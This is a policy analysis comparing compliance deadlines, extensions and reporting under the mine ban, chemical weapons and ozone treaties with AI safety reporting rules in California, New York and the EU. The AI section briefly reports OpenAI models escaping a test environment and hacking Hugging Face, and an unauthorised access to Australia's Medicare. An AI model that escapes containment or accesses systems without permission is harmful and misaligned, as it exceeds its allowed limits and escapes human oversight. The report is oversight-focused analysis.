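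Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. These figures are weak evidence of the deadlines' effect, because about half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which have never joined the treaty.

### How many members report

Of the 163 members that owed a yearly report in 2025, 79 (48%) submitted one, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Status of implementation of the Convention by States Parties, Progress Report 2024-2025* (2025). Antigua and Barbuda last reported in 2000 and Barbados in 2003, and Tuvalu's first report has been overdue since 2012.

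The overall rate makes the reporting look worse than it is, since many of the members that didn't report have no mines to clear or destroy. The same document lists 34 states that were still clearing land, two more than Landmine Monitor's count. Of those 34, 26 had reported, or about three-quarters, compared with about 41% of all other members. Greece and Ukraine also reported. Both have been open about their stockpiles, but that has not been enough to make them finish destroying them, more than 15 years after their deadlines.

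The eight clearing states that had not reported were Cyprus, Eritrea, Niger, Palestine, Burkina Faso, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia and Nigeria. The last four asked for extensions the same year, and the other members gave them until 2028 or 2030 and asked each for yearly reports during the extension. The four applications gave the members a good deal of information on which to base their decisions. Still, members shortened the extensions of two states that applied late but took no comparable step against states that had failed to file a compulsory report.

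Reports are most useful when they let outsiders check whether a promised date is realistic. Angola reported releasing about 5.5 square kilometres in 2024, with 57 remaining. At that rate it would need about ten more years, but it promised to finish by the end of 2030, so it would have to work almost twice as fast. That is possible if donors pay for more teams, or if surveys show that some of the suspect land is free of mines. The treaty's members nevertheless called the plan workable, and anyone can check that judgment against Angola's next few reports.

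### Why clearance ran late

**Lack of money** delays many states. Landmine Monitor puts total funding for mine action at $1.07 billion in 2024, of which affected states paid $306 million. Five donors provided 62% of the international funding that year and, according to The National, the same share in 2025. Programmes are therefore vulnerable if even one donor cuts its funding. In 2025, the United States froze its foreign aid, which disrupted clearance programmes around the world.

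Donors also neglect some states that could finish clearance with a little money. Ukraine received a third of international funding in 2024, while five of the 12 members with less than five square kilometres of mined land received nothing for clearance. In 2025 five affected African states received no international support, according to OhmyNews (2026), a South Korean news site citing the 2026 edition. An extension changes little for such states unless money comes with it. In 2025 the members had a working group study a voluntary trust fund, and they expected to decide on it by their meeting of 30 November to 4 December 2026.

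**Conflict** is a different problem, since more money doesn't give deminers access to a battlefield. The Democratic Republic of the Congo made its plan conditional on a ceasefire. Colombia asked for an extension to the end of 2030 but told the other members that it did not expect to finish by then, because armed groups keep laying mines and blocking access. The members granted the request anyway. They could hardly have expected deminers to work under fire, but a date that the applicant expects to miss is more a time to review the situation again than a deadline.

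**Newly found contamination** can lengthen a programme even when a state is working hard. In seven member states the known mined area grew in 2024 because surveyors found contamination that nobody had known about. A government that surveys carefully will find more mines and seem to fall behind, so punishing every upward revision would discourage surveys. The members seem to understand this. When Nigeria asked for three years, mainly to find out how much contamination it has, they welcomed its asking for only the time it needed to gather data and draw up a proper plan.

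Burkina Faso's case is less clear. Its first report said that it had no mined areas, but it later discovered newly mined ones, so its delay can be attributed to conflict as much as to discovery. Algeria had already declared clearance complete when more mined land was found. It regards the remaining mined land as residual and has no current deadline, according to Mine Action Review's *SRAAP Results of 2025 monitoring relating to survey and clearance*.

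Several of these causes often affect the same state. Cambodia, for example, needs both donors and Thailand's cooperation. This makes it hard to judge an applicant's effort from its progress alone. Nine states with clearance deadlines either released no land in 2024 or did not report on it. They include Sudan, which was at war, and Cyprus and Guinea-Bissau, whose circumstances are different from Sudan's.

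### Did the extensions help, or did they empty the deadline?

The extensions arguably kept states working on mine clearance that most could not have finished in ten years. More than half of the affected members reduced their mined area in 2024. None of the 34 states still clearing mines in late 2025 has withdrawn from the treaty, although Ukraine has tried to suspend it. A state that applies for more time has to produce a plan, answer other governments' questions and publicly set out its remaining work. Chayes and Chayes would recommend something similar for states that are willing to comply but lack the means.

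Critics can point to the same December meeting, where members granted extensions to all 14 applicants. Seven of them had earlier committed to finish by the deadline they were asking to extend. Six of the new deadlines fall on 31 December 2030. "2030 seems to be the new 2025," said Katrin Atkins, a researcher for Landmine Monitor, according to UN News (2025). If every applicant gets more time, the deadline gives a finance minister little reason to fund deminers instead of roads.

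Argentina's extension is the best example of a deadline with no practical effect. Its request concerns the Falkland Islands, which it claims but does not control, and where the United Kingdom declared clearance complete in 2020. Argentina was the only applicant by October 2025 to submit no multi-year work plan. It received three more years, which protects its legal claim, but it will not clear any mines in that time because it can't get to the land and there may be none left there.

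The disagreement depends on what would have happened if the members had refused extensions. A refused state would be in breach of the treaty, but Greece and Ukraine have been in breach of the stockpile duty for 18 and 16 years, and the embarrassment did not make either finish destroying its mines. Two cases are not many, and Ukraine has had a war to fight, but they count against the idea that strict dates alone would have cleared the minefields by now. Some donors might also have stopped funding a refused state, which would have slowed clearance.

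On balance, the deadlines have become almost nominal, but applying for extensions is still useful because it brings a state back every few years with a new plan and an account of the last one. The members could have made this process more effective by giving shorter extensions to states with missing reports or implausible plans, as they did for late applicants. They could also have distinguished applicants that lacked money from those that lacked access, since a donor can help only the first group.

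### The five withdrawals

In 2025, members gave notice of withdrawal for the first time. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania did so on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025). A withdrawal takes effect after six months unless the state is then in an armed conflict, so the last of the five left in February 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that the five cited the "security situation in our region", meaning the threat from Russia.

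We can learn little about extensions from these withdrawals, because none of the five countries was still clearing land. All five had also filed their yearly reports for 2025. They objected to the permanent ban on having mines, which more time would not have changed.

The departures show that a state can meet an obligation and later undo that work. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers, starting in 2026, according to The National. That is more than a quarter of the number that members have destroyed since 1999. Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028. The other members could only note the departures with regret, because the treaty gives every state the right to leave.

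Ukraine did not have that option, because a state at war that gives notice of withdrawal remains bound until the conflict ends. This is probably why Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead. The members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension, and several governments lodged formal objections. According to Human Rights Watch, Ukraine has continued to produce and use mines, including some dropped from drones. The wartime rule kept Ukraine legally bound, but the other members had no way to make it comply.

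## What do the chemical weapons and ozone treaties add?

The Mine Ban Treaty has no standing inspectorate, no fund and no limit on how often a member can extend its clearance deadline. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors and a fixed limit on extra time. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, has a fund that helps developing countries comply. Both the convention and the protocol also set percentage targets that members must meet before the final deadline.

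### The destruction schedule for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997. It bans chemical weapons and gives members that own them ten years to destroy the most dangerous ones, which include mustard gas and the nerve agents sarin and VX. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* divides the ten years into four milestones, and by each one a member must have destroyed a set share of its declared stock.

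| Time since the treaty took effect | Date | Minimum share destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 29 April 2000 | 1% |
| 5 years | 29 April 2002 | 20% |
| 7 years | 29 April 2004 | 45% |
| 10 years | 29 April 2007 | 100% |

A member also had to finish testing its first destruction plant within two years. The 1% milestone is small, but a state can't reach it without a working plant. A member could still be on schedule with 55% of its stock left after seven years, but it would then have three years to destroy more than it had in the previous seven.

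According to the annex, the order of destruction takes account of members' security while they disarm, the need to build confidence early, and the experience they gain along the way. Percentage targets help with security because two rivals that destroy the same shares of their stockpiles on the same dates keep roughly the same balance until both reach zero.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's deadlines run from the day the treaty took effect, whereas the Mine Ban Treaty's run from the day each member becomes bound. Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 2004, so it had little more than three years until the ten-year deadline. States that joined after that deadline came under special rules.

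The Chemical Weapons Convention (OPCW, 1993) also has separate rules for extending a milestone and extending the final deadline. A member that expects to miss a milestone must apply at least 180 days ahead and explain how it will meet the next one. The later dates don't move, so a state with extra time to reach 20% destruction must still reach 45% by year seven.

Extending the final deadline was harder. A member had to apply by April 2006, a year before the deadline, with its reasons and a detailed plan. The conference of all members decided on the recommendation of the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states. Any extension had to be the minimum necessary. The Council had to attach conditions, including specific steps to fix whatever was delaying the programme, and the member had to report every 90 days. No extension could go beyond 29 April 2012, 15 years after the treaty took effect.

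Inspectors check the figures at each stage. A member first declares how much of each chemical it has and where, and after that may move weapons out of storage only to destroy them. Inspectors count the stock and seal it where necessary. The member must give the inspection team at least four hours' notice of each shipment to the destruction plant, and inspectors check the load when it arrives. They may stay at the plant throughout the active phase of destruction, watch the process in person and through instruments, and examine what comes out. The OPCW's secretariat confirms the member's figure only after these checks.

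This takes a lot of staff. Possessor states paid the direct costs of monitoring, according to CBW Events, which reports on the treaty's meetings. In return, other governments could rely on the percentages.

### What happened at the 2012 limit

South Korea and India each had an estimated 2,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. Both received extensions and met their new deadlines, with South Korea finishing destruction in July 2008 and India in March 2009. Albania had only 16 tonnes and never applied for an extension, but it missed its April 2007 deadline by about two months, reportedly because its incinerator burned out.

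Russia and the United States had far more to destroy. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000, according to Asada's *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014). In December 2006, the treaty's members gave both countries until April 2012, the latest date it allowed. Russia had fallen behind early, destroying its first 1% only in 2003, three years late.

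The OPCW reported that by the end of 2011 the United States had destroyed 90% of its most dangerous chemical weapons and Russia 60%. The United States had destroyed about 2,000 tonnes that year and had about 3,000 left. At that rate it would have finished in another year and a half, but it took eleven and a half years. Russia would have needed four more years at its 2011 rate and took nearly six.

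The American projection fails because the last tenth of the weapons required different work from the rest. They were in Colorado and Kentucky, where Congress had told the Army to look for alternatives to incineration after local opposition, and the new plants were not ready. A regulator could make the same mistake if it judges an application for more time by the share of work completed, because when a developer has secured nine of its ten data centres, the last one may be the hardest.

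Money was also a problem, particularly for Russia. In 2002 the G8 group of wealthy countries promised to raise up to $20 billion over ten years for a wider programme against weapons of mass destruction, which included destroying chemical weapons. When Russia finished, the OPCW's Director-General thanked the states that had assisted it (OPCW, 2017). According to CBW Events, most governments blamed the delays on technical and economic problems rather than political unwillingness.

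Neither state could apply for more time, because the treaty allowed none. The members could have tried to change the treaty, or used its formal measures against a state in breach, such as suspending some of its rights. They did neither. In December 2011 the conference used its general powers to adopt a decision, OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011), which covered Russia, the United States and Libya. If they missed the deadline, each had to:

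- submit a detailed plan with its own planned completion date, and destroy the remaining weapons "in the shortest time possible";
- report and give a closed briefing at every regular session of the Executive Council, and do the same at the yearly conference;
- invite the Council's chair, the Director-General and a delegation of Council members to see the work and meet officials and, if possible, parliamentarians. The delegation would visit Russia and the United States in alternate years, and Libya every two years.

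The Director-General also had to report separately on each state's progress, using information from inspectors who had been inside its plants. Members could then compare a government's account of its problems with the Director-General's report.

The general public learned less because the members held many of the discussions behind closed doors. In 2013 they held the first classified session at one of the treaty's five-yearly reviews, partly to discuss the late states, as CBW Events reported. Governments have good reasons to keep information about chemical weapons secret, but the secrecy meant journalists and campaigners couldn't check progress as closely as Landmine Monitor can check mine clearance.

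Iran objected to the decision. Its soldiers had suffered Iraqi chemical attacks in the 1980s, and it was a rival of the United States. It wanted the members to recognise the breach, report it to the United Nations and set a strict new time limit. The decision did none of these, and the Council would only consider and note the date each state chose for itself.

States later judged their success by those dates. In September 2017, more than five years after the treaty's final deadline, Russia's foreign minister said the country had finished "ahead of schedule", according to DW's *Russia destroys last Cold War-era chemical weapons* (2017). The US finished on 7 July 2023, and its Department of Defense similarly said this met a commitment to finish by 30 September 2023.

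The cap did not make either large possessor finish on time, but it seems to have had some effect. Without it, the members could have granted another extension on the old terms, as the Mine Ban Treaty's members do. Because they couldn't, Russia and the United States had to accept visits and a yearly review in addition to regular reports. Both might have finished at about the same time anyway, since they had already spent heavily on their programmes and kept saying they would complete them.

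OPCW (2023) announced that inspectors had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons that members had declared. The inspectors could not verify stocks that a government had hidden, as Syria showed.

### How the ozone treaty cuts by steps

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The best known are CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. The protocol limits both a country's production of these chemicals and its *consumption*, which means production plus imports minus exports. Each government decides how to meet the limits, and recycled chemicals don't count as consumption, according to *The Montreal protocol must act to prevent global climate change*.

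Each limit is a percentage of a *baseline*, the amount a country produced or consumed in a given year or on average over several years. Under the original treaty, a developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay its cuts by ten years, as long as its consumption stayed within 0.3 kilograms per person during the delay.

The current schedule for HCFCs, which partly replaced CFCs and do less damage to ozone, shows how the steps work. For developing countries, the baseline is average consumption in 2009 and 2010. The percentages below come from the treaty's *Article 5*, as published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), and the tonnages are for an invented country with a baseline of 1,000 tonnes.

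| From 1 January | Limit as share of baseline | Yearly limit for the invented country |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 100% | 1,000 tonnes |
| 2015 | 90% | 900 tonnes |
| 2020 | 65% | 650 tonnes |
| 2025 | 32.5% | 325 tonnes |
| 2030 | 0%, with a small allowance | 250 tonnes in total over ten years |

The allowance after 2030 is mainly for servicing refrigerators, air conditioners and fire-protection equipment that already exist on that date. It averages 2.5% of the baseline a year, which is 25 tonnes here, but the country can use more in some years if it keeps to the ten-year total. Unlike the AI Act's open-ended exemption for older high-risk systems, this exemption has a fixed quantity and an end date.

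A baseline also gives countries a reason to cheat, or at least to delay cuts. Governments agreed to this schedule in 2007, before the baseline years, so a country that used more HCFCs in 2009 and 2010 would have higher limits for the next two decades. The parties had guarded against this with CFCs by setting a developing country's baseline at the lower of its 1995 to 1997 average and 0.3 kilograms per person. The HCFC schedule has no such cap. Lawmakers who measure progress in AI safety from a future starting point would face the same problem, and could avoid it by using a past year or by capping the baseline.

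The treaty now also covers HFCs, which don't harm ozone but warm the climate, and it gives developing countries two schedules for them. The main group had to stop increasing its use in 2024 and must cut to 20% of its baseline by 2045. A second group has until 2028 to stop increasing its use but must cut to 15% by 2047. The group that starts later must therefore make the deeper cut, which is unusual and partly offsets the benefit of the extra time.

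### Who pays, and what happens if they don't

Industrialised countries pay into the Multilateral Fund, which covers the agreed extra costs of compliance in developing countries, such as converting a refrigerator factory to a different chemical. In October 2023, the parties agreed a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026. Donor and recipient countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund.

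Article 5 also says, in paragraph 5, that developing countries' capacity to comply, and their actual compliance, "will depend upon" effective finance and the transfer of technology. A draft that UNEP has published still had both "be subject to" and "depend upon" in brackets as alternatives. "Subject to" would have made it easier to argue that a country owed nothing until it was paid. The wording the negotiators chose can also be read as a prediction that developing countries won't manage without help.

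Under paragraph 6, a developing country that has taken "all practicable steps" but still can't comply because the finance or technology is inadequate can notify the treaty's secretariat in writing. The secretariat passes the notice to the other parties, who decide at their next meeting what to do. Paragraph 7 bars the use of the treaty's non-compliance procedure against that country until then, or for longer if the parties choose to extend this protection.

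Suppose the invented country needed $5 million to convert its factories before the 2025 cut and received only $1 million. It could send a notice in 2024, and the parties would have to consider whether the fund had provided too little support. They might find more money, or conclude that the government could have done more with what it had. The notice would not by itself raise the country's limit from 325 tonnes.

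Unlike the Mine Ban Treaty, the Montreal Protocol gives donors a reason to pay, because a recipient country can cite inadequate funding as an excuse for not meeting its obligations. Once the money has arrived, recipients have less of an excuse. A government could still blame donors for delays it caused itself, and the other parties would have to judge whether it had taken all practicable steps. If they can't reach consensus, the decision needs separate majorities of developing and industrialised countries, so neither group can outvote the other.

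### Reports and late parties under the ozone treaty

All 198 parties to the Montreal Protocol must report their production, imports and exports of controlled substances each year. Nearly all have done so in recent years, compared with about half of the Mine Ban Treaty's members in 2025. One likely reason is that developing countries need the figures to get money from the protocol's fund, which also pays for staff in national ozone offices to collect them. The figures are also simpler to compile than a survey of minefields.

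When a party exceeds its limit or fails to report, the case goes to the Implementation Committee, a group of ten governments. The committee asks the party for an explanation and usually for a plan with dated targets. It then recommends a decision to the full meeting of the parties. In a typical decision, the parties record the breach, accept the plan, and agree to treat the country as a member in good standing while it keeps to the plan. The country can continue to receive assistance. But the parties warn that if it falls behind, they may take stronger measures, such as stopping other countries from supplying it with the chemical.

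This is effectively a conditional extension. The party remains formally in breach, but in practice its new targets replace the old ones.

Russia was late under this treaty too. In 1995 it told the other parties that it could not stop using CFCs by the 1996 deadline for industrialised countries. It wasn't eligible for the Multilateral Fund, but other international funding was available. The parties linked the funding to Russia's progress and restricted its exports of the chemicals. Russia stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000, about five years late. With its economy collapsing, it might well have taken longer without the money, although the collapse had already reduced its demand for CFCs.

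### The three treaties on five points

| | Mine Ban Treaty (clearance) | Chemical Weapons Convention | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Measurable baseline** | Often uncertain, because states keep finding mined land | Declared tonnes, which inspectors count | Tonnes produced and consumed in set years |
| **Milestones** | None in the treaty, some in extension plans | 1%, 20%, 45% and 100% | Percentages over one or more decades |
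| **Money** | Voluntary aid | Owners pay, with some foreign aid | A fund for developing countries |
| **Independent checks** | None as a matter of routine | Inspectors at storage sites and plants | Mostly national figures, with scientists measuring the air |
| **Cap on extensions** | None on the number of renewals | 15 years in total | None, but late parties get dated plans |

The other points depend most on the baseline, since a percentage means little without a known starting amount. A tonne of sarin or HCFCs is much the same in every country, but few AI safety duties have a comparable unit. A regulator could count the people with access to a developer's model weights, but halving that number would not necessarily halve the risk of theft.

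The treaties with milestones gave governments earlier warning of trouble. Russia missed its 2000 deadline for destroying 1% of its chemical weapons and reached that level three years late. Other governments therefore knew that its programme was in difficulty 12 years before the final limit. The AI laws described earlier mostly set a start date for each duty, so a regulator may have no formal sign that a company is behind until that date.

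*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five international security arrangements and concludes that strong inspection powers have been vital to the OPCW. It contrasts the OPCW with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspections and whose members did not detect a secret Soviet weapons programme until defectors exposed it. The Montreal Protocol is a partial exception to this argument, because it has worked well with figures that governments mostly report themselves.

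The production figures that governments report under the ozone treaty have been wrong at least once. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical that factories should have stopped making by 2010, had been rising for several years, even though governments had been reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted. The scientists could detect the emissions without permission to enter a factory because CFC-11 spreads through the air and instruments around the world can measure it. Copying an AI model's weights leaves no such trace for outsiders to measure.

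The evidence for caps on extensions is weaker. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strictest cap, but the two countries with the largest stockpiles missed it by years, while the Montreal Protocol has done well without one. A cap may be most useful where members would otherwise renew extensions out of habit, as they have for mine clearance, but it won't help much if the parties know in advance that they will have to tolerate a breach.

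### Why the ozone treaty did better

By UN estimates, the parties to the Montreal Protocol have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. Developing countries had to end nearly all their use of CFCs by 2010, and the great majority did so on time. Countries kept to deadlines less well under both of the weapons treaties.

The design probably deserves some of the credit. The fund made compliance affordable, and the grace period made it easier for poor countries to join. Trade rules also encouraged them to join. Article 4 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol* (2019), in the National University of Singapore's edition, controls trade with countries outside the treaty, so staying out could cut a country off from suppliers and customers. Article 4B requires import and export licences, which help governments track what crosses their borders. The parties can also tighten the schedule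 for a chemical they already control without negotiating a new treaty, and have done so several times as substitutes improved.

The ozone treaty also succeeded for reasons outside its design. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter. Governments could therefore reduce supply by regulating a few firms. Those firms could also sell many of the substitutes, so a ban on CFCs created a market for their new products. Some users saved money by switching, such as electronics manufacturers that began cleaning circuit boards with water-based products.

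A state that destroys nerve gas or clears a minefield has no replacement product to sell. Clearing mines can return farmland to use, but that benefits villagers rather than the ministry that pays for the work. Better drafting therefore does not explain the whole difference in results between these treaties and the ozone treaty. There is no way to test directly whether that treaty's fund or the substitute products mattered more.

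Like the CFC industry, frontier AI has few producers, at least while training a leading system remains so expensive. But its commercial incentives are less favourable. A developer may win some customers by being safer, but if it delays a release to secure its weights, it bears the cost while a less careful rival can sell a similar model sooner.

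## What must AI developers report, and do the reports show whether they comply?

AI developers produce four kinds of report: a safety framework, a report on each new model, a periodic summary of risks for an authority, and incident reports. These are mostly written descriptions of practices that the developers largely design themselves, unlike the tonnages that members of the ozone treaty report, which anyone can compare with a limit.

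California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice have the most detailed rules. The California terms come from AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted law in a public archive of AI legislation. The New York terms come from the New York Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the January print of the amendments that the governor signed in March. The EU terms come from the safety and security chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

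### Safety frameworks

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework that covers ten subjects. These include the developer's capability thresholds, its safeguards for dangerous models, its use of outside assessors, its security for unreleased model weights, and the risks from its own use of its models.

The law addresses *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

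SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of safety for the framework. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer with modest safeguards can therefore comply by describing them accurately and keeping to them. New York's wording is slightly stricter. Developers there must describe "in detail" how they "handle" each subject, while developers in California must describe how they "approach" it. This gives New York's regulator a better argument against a vague framework.

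Companies that sign the EU Code must divide each major risk into tiers, say which safeguards each tier requires, and justify the level of risk they will accept. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached. The AI Office can later compare these estimates with what happened. A company that keeps reaching new tiers earlier than it predicted is probably planning its safeguards too late.

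EU signatories must review their framework at least every 12 months once a model is on the market. The review must list each time the company did not follow the framework, explain why, and include a plan to fix the problem if there is a risk of further lapses. SB 53 also requires a yearly review but does not require developers to list their lapses.

### Reports on new models

In California, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A small frontier developer's report need only cover basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company, and need not mention catastrophic risk. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework. It may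 include all this in a *system card*, the longer technical document that many developers already publish with a model.

The duty begins when the developer makes the model available to a third party for purposes other than testing, so it doesn't cover internal use before release.

The EU's version is much fuller, but the company gives it to the AI Office and publishes only a summary, where necessary. The company must explain how it ran and scored each relevant evaluation, and include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The samples can help officials spot a badly designed test that they might miss from the score alone. For example, if a model "failed" to plan a cyberattack, they can check whether it lacked the ability or refused to answer.

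The AI Office should receive this report by the time the model goes on the market. A company that the Office believes is acting in good faith may take up to 15 more business days if it files an interim report first. A company must then update the report for each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless, for example, the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

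### Risk summaries for authorities

Periodic summaries provide some information about risks before a model is released. Every three months, a large frontier developer in California must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law.

A developer may choose a different schedule as long as it is reasonable and the developer tells the office in writing. In New York, the regulator must agree to the schedule. The difference could matter when a developer starts using a much more capable model internally each month, because a half-yearly summary might then describe models that its staff have stopped using.

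Both states ask for a summary of *any* assessment, so a developer that carried out none in a quarter may have nothing to file. It would still have to follow its framework, which must describe how it assesses internal risks. But if the framework is vague about how often the developer does this, officials can't easily tell whether it skipped an assessment or had none due that quarter.

Officials also need time and expertise to read what they receive. New York will charge large frontier developers for the cost of administering its law, so its office should have some money for staff. SB 53 creates no such charge.

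### Incident reports

The three sets of rules differ most in how quickly a developer must report an incident, and in which incidents count.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time limit** | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| **Start of the clock** | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has enough facts to reasonably believe so | The company becomes aware that its model was involved |
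| **Imminent risk of death or serious injury** | 24 hours after discovery, to an appropriate authority such as the police | Same | No separate limit |
| **Stolen weights** | Only if death or bodily injury results | Same | Included among serious cybersecurity breaches |
| **Later reports** | Optional | Optional | Every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution |
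| **Recipient** | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

Both state laws define a *critical safety incident* narrowly. The term covers theft or alteration of model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Deception counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

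In the earlier example of a developer whose weights are stolen in month 9, neither state would require a report unless the theft led to death or injury. A report made after someone was killed or injured would come too late for the authorities to warn anyone. The EU Code would require the company to report the theft within five days of learning of it.

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The definition in California's SB 53 did not cover the attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake.

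OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law. It wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports. Monitoring would help developers notice such attacks sooner. But unless the legislature also widens the definition of an incident, a developer could detect a similar attack and still have no duty to report it to the state.

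### The Medicare case

An access incident in 2026 involving OpenAI and Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, shows why it matters when a reporting deadline starts to run. The access took place on 18 June. OpenAI discovered it in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

The deadline under each set of rules depends on the day in August when OpenAI discovered the access. The table gives the earliest and latest possible deadlines, and what the deadline would have been if counted from the event itself. The table assumes that the incident was a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU Code and that OpenAI understood what had happened on the day it discovered the access.

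| Rule | Clock starts on 18 June | Clock starts on 1 August | Clock starts on 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53 (15 days)** | 3 July | 16 August | 15 September |
| **RAISE Act (72 hours)** | 21 June | 4 August | 3 September |
| **EU Code (5 days)** | 23 June | 6 August | 5 September |

A report made on 10 September would have missed the New York and EU deadlines, regardless of when OpenAI discovered the access. It would have met California's deadline only if OpenAI discovered the access on or after 26 August.

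At least 44 of the 84 days passed before any of these clocks would have started. A developer that rarely checks what its models are doing will discover incidents later, so its reporting deadlines will also fall later. Starting the clock when the incident occurs wouldn't solve this, since a developer can't report an incident it hasn't discovered. A better rule would require developers to monitor their models and to state in each report when they discovered the incident.

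None of the three texts lists the date of discovery among the required contents of an incident report. California and New York require the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The EU Code's list is much longer and includes the chain of events, the victims and the root cause. Officials could therefore receive a complete report and be unable to tell whether it was on time. New York's regulator could fix this without new legislation because it has the power to add reporting requirements.

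The wording also leaves unclear what counts as discovery. A developer in California could argue that it discovered unusual activity in August but did not discover a *critical safety incident* until it knew the consequences. New York's rule makes this argument harder, because the reporting period starts once the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. The California Assembly's analysis of SB 53 describes the limit as 15 days from the incident, but the enacted law counts from discovery. In the Medicare case, counting from discovery makes the deadline at least 44 days later.

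OpenAI may not have owed California a report. Even if one of its frontier models accessed Medicare without permission, the incident would count under SB 53 only if it caused the kinds of harm described above, or if the model deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a greater catastrophic risk. Exposing confidential records is not enough. New York uses the same definition, and its law doesn't apply until January 2027.

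The EU Code probably would have covered the incident if an OpenAI model was responsible and the breach was serious, because the Code specifically includes cyberattacks. Its reporting rules don't exclude incidents outside Europe, although a company might argue that the AI Act has a narrower reach. But the report would have gone to Brussels, and none of the three rules would have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government, except perhaps if lives had been at imminent risk. California can share incident reports with bodies including the federal government, but not with foreign governments. New York's regulator may share reports with "other governmental entities", which could arguably include Australia's government.

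### How good the published documents are

Researchers have mostly studied what companies publish because they can't observe the companies' practices. The Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they disclose about their main models. Its December 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average was about 40, down from 58 in 2024, but the researchers had changed the indicators and added new companies, so the fall does not prove that the same companies became more secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose most of this information and stay in business.

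*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks, the documents that SB 53 and the EU Code rely on, against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice from all 12 frameworks would score only 52%. A common weakness was the lack of a quantitative limit on acceptable risk, which makes it hard to say that a company has taken on too much risk.

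A company could score low partly because it does more than it writes down. But companies wrote these frameworks largely to explain their approach to safety, so it seems unlikely that many left out their best practices. Some criteria from industries such as nuclear power may also suit AI poorly, since engineers know far more about how a reactor fails than about how an AI system does. Both studies came out before SB 53 began to apply, so they can't show whether the law has improved matters.

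### The complaint against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, has made the most detailed public allegation about compliance with SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI broke the law at least three times in 2026, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework. Under it, the company assesses each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then assigns the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and each tier requires particular safeguards. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini reports that none of the three system cards mentions the tiers.

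OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It had evaluated the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how the practices in that framework align with regulatory requirements. OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating for cyber risk under the older framework, so it did assess some of the dangers.

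This defence is weaker for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess that risk. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework and summarise the assessments it carries out under that framework. If OpenAI assigned a tier for loss of control, it should have published a summary of the result. If it didn't assign one, it appears not to have followed its own framework. A court might accept OpenAI's reading of how the two documents fit together, but none has ruled on it.

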